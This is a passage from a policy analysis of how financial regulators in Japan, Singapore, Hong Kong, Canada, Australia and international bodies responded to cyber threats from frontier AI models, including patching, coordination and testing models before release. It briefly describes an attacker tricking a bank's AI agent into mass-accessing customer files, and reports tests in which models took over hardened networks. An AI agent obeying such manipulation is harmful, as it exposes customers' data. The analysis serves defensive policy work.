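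Even if regulators used these powers fully, they could not reach a developer that has no important financial customers, but other laws can. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties, so the ECB and the ESRB would have to work through it. The American export directive took effect at once, but it cut foreign banks off from a defensive tool.

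The critics are right that banking rules cannot reach AI developers, but that does not mean financial authorities should supervise them. Central banks know little about training AI models, and a developer's decisions affect hospitals and power companies as much as banks. Financial authorities would be more useful if they could tell the responsible body which software the payment system depends on, so that developers and software companies fix flaws in that software first.

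Rules for developers would also leave a large gap, because no British, European or American authority can recall an open-weight model once someone has published it abroad. Banks would still need to patch their systems quickly and be able to rebuild them. The authorities are right to rely on existing rules here, as long as supervisors enforce them. The ECB's 92% figure suggests that many banks were not managing even the older threats well.

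## Assessments in Asia, Australia, Canada and South Africa

Banks in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Australia, Canada and South Africa depend heavily on AI models and software from American companies. Their supervisors have less influence over those companies than the US government does, and most had to assess the risk before local firms could use the newest models. They did so by questioning firms and AI developers, examining large banks and reading test results from abroad.

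### Joint groups of officials and firms

On 24 April 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks and representatives of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The banks told her that each could learn only so much about the threat alone. She proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). The comparison was loose, because Glasswing gave its members a model for searching their own software, while the Japanese group was set up to discuss the threat and agree on responses.

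Katayama argued that finance needed special attention because its firms are closely connected and deal with one another in real time, so an attack on one could quickly affect markets and confidence. She acknowledged that officials expected long disruptions but could not yet say where or how they would happen.

The group first met on 14 May. Okasaka reported that it had 36 members, was chaired by the head of information security at the Mizuho banking group, and would receive information from the US government. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists large and online banks, associations of small banks and insurers, the Bank of Japan and the country's AI Safety Institute. It also lists 12 technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Japanese firms NTT Data and Fujitsu.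 The agency keeps the discussions secret because they concern security.

Eight days later the agency sent financial firms nine measures and gave them about a month to act. The Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026) deals mostly with who will install all the patches. The agency says banks should start with critical systems that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking, and move staff from other projects if necessary. They should also check that their suppliers' contracts cover patching at night and on holidays.

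The agency also wanted banks to find out whether suppliers could serve many customers at once. For example, a supplier that maintains systems for 40 regional banks might promise each of them to install critical patches within two days, but have enough staff for only ten banks a day. It can keep its promise to any one bank, but if all 40 need the same patch, half will get it late. A bank that asks only about its own contract may get a truthful and reassuring answer. The agency could learn more by asking the supplier about all 40 banks, which is a good reason to include suppliers in the group.

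Two of the measures carry their own risks. One is that banks should consider testing patches less widely, which the agency admits could cause more failures. The other is that banks should decide in advance when to switch off their own services to protect them from an attack. This may prevent a theft if one bank does it alone, but if many banks do it on the same day, their customers suffer much the same disruption that an attacker would have caused.

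AI developers are useful members of the group because they know their models best and may be able to warn of new ones. But they also sell defensive tools, so they have an interest in how banks see the threat. Because the discussions are secret, outsiders cannot judge how much the developers influence them. The published measures are reassuring, since they consist largely of ordinary maintenance and none requires a bank to buy an AI model.

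Singapore's taskforce is much smaller. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both the central bank and the supervisor of the whole financial sector, runs it with the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS). MAS and ABS (2026) announced the taskforce on 28 July, although its members had been meeting since May. They include the three large local banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB), the stock exchange, and two payment services companies (NETS and Banking Computer Services). The announcement names no insurers, foreign banks or AI developers.

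The taskforce will share experience of using AI for defence, test new tools and write guidance for the industry. It had no findings to report in July. The trials could eventually provide evidence that discussion cannot, such as how many real flaws a tool finds in a bank's software and how many false alarms it raises. The results would be most useful to other banks if the taskforce also published the failures.

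In Hong Kong, the Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks brings together financial authorities, financial firms, government departments and cyber experts. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), a letter of 2 June to the heads of all banks, does not name the members. One of the group's main aims is to prevent some firms from knowing much less than others about fast-moving developments abroad. If a global bank with a branch in Hong Kong learns of a new kind of attack in New York, it can warn local banks through the group, though members can share only what they know and are free to disclose.

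The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, is also working with them on a framework to test how well they respond to and recover from a breach. It planned a first trial with selected banks for late 2026. In the meantime, it told banks that had decided against keeping a third, specially protected copy of their data to reconsider. Such a copy matters most in a destructive attack, when an intruder may wipe both a bank's main records and its ordinary backup.

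### Letters and bulletins

A letter is the quickest way for a supervisor to reach every firm, and it requires little new research. MAS sent its first on 17 April, ten days after Mythos Preview was announced. According to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), MAS was responding to that model and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, and warned that access to such models might not stay restricted. It asked firms to check basic controls and consider whether their security teams could cope with many more attacks. Oh's *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats; boards told to own risks* (2026) reported that MAS met the heads of major financial institutions in early May.

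Also in April, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sent a bulletin titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to chief technology, security and risk officers, according to documents Reuters obtained through an access-to-information request. In it, OSFI warns that attackers could exploit many institutions at nearly the same time if those institutions scan for flaws only periodically and patch on fixed dates. For instance, if 20 banks all install patches on the first weekend of the month and a serious flaw becomes public on the tenth, all 20 may stay exposed for about three weeks. Banks could spread out this exposure by varying their patch dates, or shorten it by patching urgent flaws immediately.

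OSFI expects constant repairs to put lasting pressure on banks and their suppliers, and does not treat the threat as a one-off event. It also warns that firms that do not use AI for defence could fall further behind attackers. But it presents most of its advice as measures that institutions "can consider", linked to existing guidelines.

The bulletin refers readers to the British AI Security Institute (AISI), Canada's cyber agency, an industry group and the G7, but not to any new inspection of Canadian banks. It is therefore better evidence of what OSFI thinks attackers could do than of how exposed Canadian banks are. Japan's agency relied on the same AISI test of Mythos Preview, so its agreement with OSFI adds little independent support. The agency also cautioned that nobody had yet established whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That caveat became less reassuring more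 than six months later, on 1 December 2026, when AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a much better protected test network.

In July OSFI published a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about institutions' own use of AI. Canadian authorities had studied that subject in some depth before Mythos Preview. Four workshops in 2025 brought together more than 170 people from banks, insurers, universities and public bodies, including the Bank of Canada. The workshops' final report came out on 23 March 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks* (2026). The resulting framework appeared two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although Crisanto and colleagues seem to count it among the responses to the model.

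The South African Reserve Bank, which supervises banks and insurers, wrote to the industry specifically about frontier AI. Crisanto and colleagues report that the letter set out expectations for continuous monitoring and for the role of boards and senior managers. The letter shows that the Reserve Bank took the threat seriously, but their short summary does not cover the evidence behind it or how the Reserve Bank judged the likelihood or size of the harm.

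### Reviews and roundtables in Australia

Australia has issued letters and held the broadest consultation of the countries discussed here. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, which together hold A$9.8 trillion in assets. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) supervises markets and how financial companies treat their customers.

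In late 2025 APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. In a letter to the industry on 30 April, APRA (2026) reported that all of them were adopting AI for tasks such as sorting insurance claims, processing loan applications and writing software. Some depended heavily on one supplier for several uses, but few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Many boards knew too little about the technology to scrutinise it properly and relied too much on suppliers' presentations.

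The review also found weaknesses that outside attackers could exploit. Firms did not always patch software fast enough for the new threat, and they had not adapted their access controls to AI agents. Suppose a bank gives an agent the same access as the employee it assists. The employee might open 30 customer files a day, but an attacker who tricks the agent could make it open 30,000 before anyone notices. The bank needs limits designed for the agent's speed, even if the permissions are sensible for the employee.

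APRA examined these firms directly instead of relying on a survey, but it chose only large ones and did not publish how many had each weakness. It did this work before Mythos Preview was announced, and based its remarks about that model on later discussions with the industry. APRA's letter has more force than OSFI's suggestions because APRA threatened stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that managed AI risks badly.

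ASIC followed on 8 May with a letter telling all the firms it licenses to strengthen their defences urgently, according to Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026). In June the Council of Financial Regulators, which includes both regulators, the central bank and the Treasury, told firms to keep developing contingency plans, including backup ways to make payments (quoted in Capital Brief's *Regulators and security agencies sound alarm on frontier AI threat*). That month Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA warned of a "dangerous period" and urged large banks to share their advanced defences with smaller ones, according to MLex's *Australian regulator warns of urgent risk of frontier AI models for banks* (2026).

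The two regulators then held nine roundtables in June and July, with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Participants included banks, operators of market infrastructure and mortgage brokers, as well as technology suppliers that APRA and ASIC do not regulate. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published in August, concluded mainly that firms understood the danger but had to do more to turn this awareness into tested plans.

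Participants thought that confusion over who makes decisions could be as damaging as a technical weakness. Suppose a bank's board must approve any shutdown of its payment system, and it takes three hours to reach enough directors. An intruder who took 29 minutes to move to other machines, the average CrowdStrike reports, would have done so long before the board met. The regulators suggest that boards agree beforehand on who may shut down or restore services, and test the arrangement under pressure. A firm whose directors would first debate such a decision during an attack should treat this as an urgent gap.

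The participants were less enthusiastic than OSFI about using AI for defence. They saw promise in it, but said that few firms could yet use it reliably on a large scale and that it was no substitute for basic security. The two positions are compatible, because a tool that finds many more flaws could greatly help a bank that already repairs them quickly but would do little for one that patches slowly.

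Competition law may also restrict what banks tell one another about their suppliers and plans. APRA and ASIC pointed firms to the exemptions that the competition authority can grant, and the authority took part in the roundtables. Addressing this legal risk may matter more than another appeal to share information, since a bank's lawyers could otherwise block the exchange.

The roundtables gathered a wide range of views, but firms have reasons not to admit serious weaknesses in front of their regulators and competitors. The paper also gives no figures for how many firms had tested their plans. It is good evidence of which problems firms recognise, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. ASIC (2026) welcomed more advanced firms' willingness to help others, and some of these firms had already arranged workshops. APRA (2026) reported similar discussions with the heads of pension funds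 on 24 and 30 June.

### The central banks' wider view

On 1 October, the Reserve Bank of Australia judged that the financial system had a good degree of resilience but faced growing threats from political tensions, market vulnerabilities, advances in AI and disruptions at important suppliers (Reserve Bank of Australia's *Release of Financial Stability Review* (2026)). It thinks AI is making sophisticated attacks on banks and payment systems cheaper and reducing the expertise they require, and that the threat could get worse before the benefits for defence arrive.

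The Reserve Bank is also concerned about lending to AI companies, which APRA and ASIC's paper on the roundtables did not cover. Xinhua's *Australia's central bank warns AI boom carries financial stability risks* (2026) reports that the bank drew attention to special purpose vehicles, separate companies created to own and finance a project such as a data centre. The project's debt may then stay off the technology company's balance sheet. If that company has promised to cover the project's losses, investors who look only at its reported borrowing will underestimate how much it owes.

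According to interest.co.nz, New Zealand's central bank said that emerging models such as Mythos could amplify cyber risk. It also said that borrowers might struggle to pay their mortgages if they lost their jobs to AI, a slower source of bank losses that better security at banks would not prevent.

APRA's 2024 and 2025 stress tests of Australian banks included a severe recession and an incident at a critical service provider, and found that the banks could absorb large losses and keep lending (Insurance Business' *APRA flags rising AI and cyber risks* (2026)). This is good evidence about the banks' capital, but not about how quickly they could restore payments after a cyberattack.

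### The assessments compared

The table lists the main published steps by date. The South African letter is last because Crisanto and colleagues give only its year, 2026.

| Authority | Evidence used | Main concern | Action asked of firms | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, Singapore | AI developers' new models | Attacks too fast for existing defences | Check basic controls, patching and staffing | 17 April |
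| OSFI, Canada | British tests, advice from cyber agencies | Many firms attacked almost at once | Consider faster patching and AI-based defence | April |
| APRA, Australia | Review of large firms, talks with industry | Controls lag behind AI, reliance on few suppliers | Patch promptly, map suppliers, plan fallbacks | 30 April |
| Financial Services Agency, Japan | British tests, working group | More patches than firms can install | Carry out nine measures in about a month | 22 May |
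| HKMA, Hong Kong | Reports by AI companies and researchers | Faster and more frequent attacks | Review defences, recovery plans and backups | 2 June |
| APRA and ASIC, Australia | Nine roundtables | Plans not tested | Settle crisis decisions and test recovery | August |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Review of the financial system and AI financing | Cheaper attacks, losses on AI debt | Strengthen resilience and crisis plans | 1 October |
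| South African Reserve Bank | – | Cyber risk accelerated by AI | Monitor continuously, involve boards | 2026 |

Crisanto and colleagues compare official responses in eleven jurisdictions, but they leave out mainland China and South Korea, which would both be important cases. Anthropic included South Korea in its June expansion of Project Glasswing, and South Korean banks have suffered an attack that probably used AI agents. China has leading AI developers of its own, so its banks should depend less on American permission to use a capable model. In July, AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier in cyber ability. A Chinese supervisor might therefore worry less about losing access to foreign models, but just as much about attackers who use them.

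The comparison includes only one middle-income country, South Africa, and no low-income country, so it is a poor guide to what authorities with very few specialists can do. Such an authority could not easily run nine roundtables or test banks' recovery from a breach. It could adapt Japan's nine measures, which are public and in English, and rely on AISI's tests as OSFI did, but it would have to learn about its own banks itself. If it had only three cyber specialists, they would probably learn more by asking the main software suppliers how quickly they could patch all their local customers' systems than by writing another general warning.

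### Why the assessments differ

The division of responsibilities among regulators explains some of the differences. MAS could address the whole financial sector in a single advisory because it supervises all of it. Hong Kong's banking and securities regulators had to write separately but issued their letters on the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). APRA and ASIC wrote eight days apart. Separate regulators can avoid long delays by coordinating, although in India payment companies waited five weeks longer than banks.

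The structure of the banking system matters more for the choice of method. Singapore can bring its large local banks and payment operators together in one small group. Japan has hundreds of regional and cooperative banks, and many of its financial firms rely on outside suppliers to run their systems, so it invited trade associations and technology companies to join its group. A group like Singapore's can agree on a trial quickly, while one like Japan's is more likely to discover that small banks are all waiting for the same engineers.

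MAS, OSFI, APRA and the Japanese agency all issued their first warnings before the June expansion of Glasswing. That expansion included Australia, Canada and Japan; Crisanto and colleagues' partial list of countries does not name Singapore, Hong Kong or South Africa. Access to the models therefore seems to have influenced what authorities asked for later more than it influenced their first warnings. In June, APRA encouraged organisations with early access to share what they learned about defence, which is possible only if some local organisations have that access.

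The authorities also differ in how much they say about dependence on foreign AI companies, partly because of timing. On 24 June, twelve days after the American export directive cut off an AI provider, APRA warned that an overseas government could do this. Singapore's first advisory, OSFI's April bulletin, Japan's nine measures and Hong Kong's letter all came before the directive, so the risk's absence from these documents is not evidence that the authorities consider it small.

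## How authorities coordinate across borders

Banks in many countries run the same software, use the same cloud companies and buy AI from the same few developers, so no national authority can fully assess the risk on its own. A Canadian supervisor can ask Canadian banks how quickly they install patches, but it cannot inspect the American company that writes the patches or an Indian bank whose software has the same flaw. An authority may also discover a weakness that mostly endangers firms it does not supervise.

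Poor coordination helped thieves long before frontier AI. In January 2015, thieves stole $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador by sending false orders through SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions. SWIFT later said nobody had told it about the theft. In February 2016, thieves used a similar method to take $81 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An earlier warning would have given the central bank a reason to check its SWIFT terminals, though it might not have prevented the theft.

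### What each channel can carry

Authorities coordinate by warning one another, agreeing on standards, rehearsing attacks and responding to crises. These tasks need different channels.

A direct call between central banks is one of the best ways to give an early warning. An official can pass on an unconfirmed suspicion within minutes if the other side trusts them. India's central bank used such contacts in April to learn about Mythos. But calls reach only the authorities that someone thinks to contact, and confidentiality laws may prevent a supervisor from naming the bank in trouble.

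Standards take much longer to develop. The Basel Committee's 2021 principles on operational resilience and the 2016 guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures both predate the new models. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest building on them with practical tools, such as extreme scenarios in which attackers use AI. The principles apply whatever the cause of a disruption, so much of their content is still useful, but some expectations may be hard to meet. Under the 2016 guidance, a payment or settlement system should be able to resume critical operations within two hours. An operator that has to reinstall everything on empty machines to remove an intruder will probably need much longer.

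Exercises test whether the people involved can work together. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across G7 countries on 18 May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). G7 authorities had already rehearsed an attack in 2019, through a technical component that many financial firms shared.

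In a crisis, authorities need money and technical help as well as information. Suppose a Japanese bank has to pay $5 billion in New York today, but the American bank that owes it the dollars is offline. The Bank of Japan cannot create dollars, but it can borrow them from the Federal Reserve under a standing agreement called a swap line and lend them to the Japanese bank. Only five central banks have a standing swap line with the Federal Reserve, so a country without one would have to use its own reserves or negotiate during the crisis. No international body has a team that could rebuild a foreign bank's computer systems.

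| Channel | What it can carry | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls between central banks | Early warnings, confidential details, requests for emergency loans | Depends on trust and existing contacts |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | A shared view of the risk, common reporting formats, advice to the G20 | Cannot compel members or AI developers |
| G7 and its Cyber Expert Group | Political commitments, exercises | Few countries, and the group only advises |
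| Basel Committee | Standards for banks | Slow, and each country has to adopt them |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Research, experiments, regular meetings of central bankers | Does not supervise banks |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Reviews and advice for nearly every country, loans to governments | Reviews are infrequent, and loans cannot restore data |

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 and 19 May, six weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, they committed to sharing more information, identifying best practices, preparing the financial sector better and mapping the cyber risks of AI models. The G7 communiqué (2026) also records consultations with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. Including these countries made sense because their banks run much of the same software.

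The commitment went further than the Cyber Expert Group's previous work on AI. The group's September 2025 statement listed questions for firms and authorities to consider but set no guidance or regulatory expectations (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, but officials had not set a date.

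### Bailey's letter and the G20's answer

The best-known international warning is a letter dated 28 August 2026 from Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB published it on 31 August, the first day of their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" because AI could change how fast attackers work, how many firms they can hit and what an attack costs. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, quotes his fear that this could "undermine market confidence system-wide", especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. The danger would also cross borders, and differences in national laws, cyber defences and recovery capabilities could make it worse, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier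 AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

The FSB's press release, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), uses the phrase "most immediate" in a passage about frontier AI, after warnings about government debt, private credit and high share prices. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) adds that Bailey was worried about investors' growing use of borrowed money and about AI companies and cloud providers investing in one another. The letter supports treating cyberattacks as the most urgent danger from frontier AI, but the most immediate risk is not necessarily the largest, and the letter does not show that cyberattacks are more likely than a market crash to cause the next crisis.

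He made different requests of governments and companies:

- Governments should make the safe and responsible release of AI models a priority. In its summary of the letter, the FSB adds that this should happen "on a global basis" (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*).
- Financial firms and their technology suppliers should repair flaws faster, and prepare for many firms or a shared supplier to fail at once. They should also be capable of the "bare metal" rebuild that the Bank of England had considered in July.

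He addressed AI developers mainly through governments, saying that many countries lacked effective procedures for the development, release and deployment of frontier models. PYMNTS interprets this as a call for regulators to make sure developers have adequate tests before release. That reading is reasonable, but the FSB's press release mentions neither compulsory tests nor a power to stop a release.

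The G20's response was much weaker than Bailey's warning. In its Chair's Statement of 1 September, the G20 (2026) welcomed investment in AI, supported using AI to strengthen cyber resilience, and recognised the importance of addressing risks, including potential financial sector risks. It did not mention testing models or controlling their release.

The G20 finance meeting produced a chair's statement instead of a joint communiqué because China objected to parts of the text, including language on large trade surpluses (Brown, 2026, *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*). A footnote to the statement lists the four paragraphs to which China objected, which concern the world economy and energy, trade imbalances and government debt. All the members present accepted the wording on AI, so the disagreement does not explain why those passages are weak.

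A day later, G20 innovation ministers ended a separate meeting in the same state, hosted by the US Commerce Department and the White House science office. RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี* reports that their statement warned against overly strict rules for emerging technologies such as AI. A government could follow both this advice and Bailey's by requiring a short, narrow test. But the innovation ministers usually have more influence over AI companies than the finance ministers do, and they were more concerned about excessive regulation.

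The finance ministers and governors said they looked forward to the FSB's sound practices for adopting AI. The final report, published in October, contains 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the June draft to address risks from frontier models, although some of its practices would help.

The FSB said in August that it was looking at what more it could do within its mandate and expertise. On 12 October Bailey sent the G20 another letter before its meeting in Bangkok. He again listed AI among the risks, along with volatile government bonds and private credit (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

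### Tracing one flaw

An invented case shows how much coordination a single flaw can require. A bank in Toronto uses a frontier model to check its software and finds a serious flaw in a free program that processes payment messages. Volunteers maintain the program. An American vendor has built it into a product used by 200 banks in 30 countries, of which only eight are Canadian. Ideally, the information would travel like this:

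1. The bank privately sends the volunteers its evidence and restricts access to its own copy of the program.
2. The volunteers start on a patch and tell the vendor.
3. The bank tells OSFI, its supervisor, and Canada's cyber agency.
4. The cyber agency alerts its counterparts abroad, and OSFI alerts foreign bank supervisors.
5. The volunteers and the vendor release their patches at the same moment.
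6. Each supervisor checks that its own banks have installed the patch.

The second step can fail because anyone can copy the program without a contract, so the volunteers may not know who uses it. The fourth step matters most for the financial system because OSFI supervises only 4% of the exposed banks.

Hardly any of these steps is legally required. Banking rules usually require firms to report incidents, but here nothing has failed yet. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must report a major incident but can choose whether to report a threat. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. That requirement would not cover a flaw that only the Toronto bank has found. If the bank repaired its own copy and told no one, it might break no law, even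 though the other 199 banks would remain exposed.

Telling everyone immediately could be worse. Suppose each organisation that learns of the flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it before the patch is ready. If the bank tells ten authorities, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. If it tells the other 199 banks, the chance is 86%. It therefore makes sense to tell a few authorities and the most important payment operators first, and the rest once the patch is ready.

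A vague warning about a software flaw is safer than a detailed one, but frontier models have made even vague warnings risky. An attacker who hears that banks are quietly disconnecting a certain program no longer needs to know where to look for the flaw, because they can tell a model to search the program.

The timing of a patch's release also matters, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch within hours. If the vendor releases it at 5 p.m. on a Friday in New York, banks in Tokyo and Mumbai, where it is already early Saturday morning, would have to install it with weekend staff, while American banks would still have people in the office. A release on Tuesday morning would be fairer, though no time suits every country.

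People can manage this process by phone for one software flaw, but they could not do so for the thousands that frontier models find. Aldasoro and colleagues call for secure channels and compatible ways of classifying flaws, so that computers can match a report from one country with software lists in another. This would be far more useful than another joint statement, but it works only if banks know which programs they run.

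### Testing models before release

Testing an AI model before its release could protect banks in every country at once, but financial authorities do not license AI developers. Although a central bank can close a bank that takes too many risks, it cannot delay the release of an AI model, even one that threatens every bank it supervises.

| Place | Who tests | Legal basis | Power to delay a release |
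|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI | Agreements with developers | None |
| United States | A testing centre in the Commerce Department | Mainly agreements with developers | None of its own, though the government can restrict exports |
| European Union | Developers, and the European Commission if it chooses | AI Act | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its approval first |
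| China | Companies offering AI services to the public, with official review | Rules on generative AI | Officials can block a public service, but their checks focus largely on content |

Testing can do little when the tester, like AISI, has no power to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In its most recent results, published about two weeks later, AISI found that the model could take over a hardened test network. By then, a foreign central bank could only warn its banks about a model that was already on sale.

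The main argument for a delay is that software makers could use the time for repairs. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If software makers get the model early and repair 10% of the remaining flaws each week, 430 are left after eight weeks:

1,000 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 430

Eight more weeks would leave about 185, so a second delay would achieve less than half as much as the first. Without early access to the model, even a long delay might achieve little, because the makers would not know what to repair. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore want defenders to get frontier models before attackers do. They also suggest encouraging operators of important financial infrastructure to take part in tests of new models. A payment operator that tried a model on a copy of its own system would learn how dangerous the model was and which flaws to fix.

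Competition is a serious objection. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the example, if a competitor releases an equally capable model after two weeks, attackers can use it while 810 of the flaws are still unfixed. The first company has then lost sales for a small gain in security. Applying the same rules to every developer in a country would solve this problem between domestic competitors but not with foreign ones, which is why Bailey asked for global action. Small developers would also find compulsory tests harder to afford. Governments could reduce both problems by testing only the most capable models, paying for the tests and setting a deadline, for example 30 days. After the deadline, the company could release the model unless the testers had found a specific danger.

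Developers may also worry about secrecy, since a stolen copy of an unreleased model would be valuable to competitors and criminals. Testers can reduce this risk by using the model on the developer's computers. The results are harder to protect. A report on exactly how a model broke into a copy of a payment system would help an attacker, so the testers would have to give central banks a summary and show the details only to the system's operator.

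Any serious test needs the kind of knowledge about attacks that national security agencies have, but these agencies also use secret software flaws for spying. The American and British governments have published procedures for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. A foreign bank could therefore reasonably doubt that every flaw found in a test run with an intelligence agency would be fixed. Governments could address this by requiring testers to report every flaw they find in financial infrastructure to the software's maker, though they may refuse to bind themselves in this way.

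Open-weight models are the hardest to control through testing, because their developers can publish from a country without a testing law, and users can remove the safeguards after a model has passed. Testing closed models would still be worthwhile, because banks would have months to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

A test before release can also come too late. OpenAI's July breach happened while the company was still evaluating its models, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered it. To cover such a breach, a law would have to address how companies contain their models during development, which Bailey's letter also mentions.

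A short compulsory test with early access for defenders looks worthwhile, even if only the countries with leading developers adopt it. Public institutes should run the test, because central banks lack the skills. Financial authorities can contribute realistic copies of payment systems and say which results would worry them. But a delay of a few weeks would protect only banks that used the time to fix their systems.

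### Where coordination breaks down

The American export directive of June is the clearest recent failure of coordination, because it cut foreign defenders off from a model while their governments were still organising a joint response. A joint test between two countries would fail in the same way if one government withdrew the other's access halfway through. Governments could agree beforehand to exempt operators of important payment systems from such restrictions, but American officials would then have to trust foreign operators to keep the models away from attackers.

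Secret intelligence is also hard to share across borders. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly urged leaders to patch faster and leave fewer systems open to attack. They could publish this because it was general advice. If the Bank of England learned through the alliance that a state was about to attack a settlement system that euro-area banks also use, it might not be allowed to tell the ECB. It could sometimes pass on an instruction, such as to disconnect a service by Thursday, without giving the reason. The ECB would then have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to interrupt payments.

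National rules on reporting software flaws can conflict too. China requires suppliers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. In 2021, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to the volunteers abroad who could fix it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not informing it promptly. A bank with offices in China and America could face similar pressure over whom to tell first.

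A bank's lawyers may stop it from sharing what it knows even when its security team is willing. If the Toronto bank wrongly blamed the vendor's product, the vendor might sue it for lost sales. The evidence might also contain customer data protected by privacy laws. Many countries could legally protect firms that share information about flaws in good faith, as Aldasoro and colleagues suggest, but Canada's protection would not bind an American court.

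Countries with few specialists are at a disadvantage because authorities share information partly in exchange for other information. An authority that seldom has any to offer may be among the last to be told. The G7 Cyber Expert Group warned in 2025 that institutions without AI expertise could be especially vulnerable. The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and reaches about 70 others through regional groups, which leaves out roughly half of the world's countries. Their banks are mostly small, but even a small loss can warn other countries, as the one in Ecuador could have.

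Even the leading authorities do not always ask banks the same questions. Anand and colleagues reported in October that US authorities asked about banks' use of AI, while European authorities asked about recovery plans. A bank with offices in New York, London and Frankfurt might therefore have to answer three sets of questions about the same network. If the supervisors compared the answers, they would learn more than any of them could alone.

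International standards can have a lasting effect even though they are not binding. Most countries with large banks adopt the Basel Committee's rules on capital, partly because foreign supervisors and investors distrust banks that ignore them. But adoption takes years. The Committee completed the Basel III rules in December 2017, and in September 2026 the G20 was still exchanging updates on how members were implementing the final parts. If a standard on AI-assisted attacks took as long, it would come too late, after many new generations of AI models had been released. In the next year or two, authorities can do more with joint exercises, agreements on who may see a software flaw before its patch is ready, and an up-to-date list of out-of-hours contacts.
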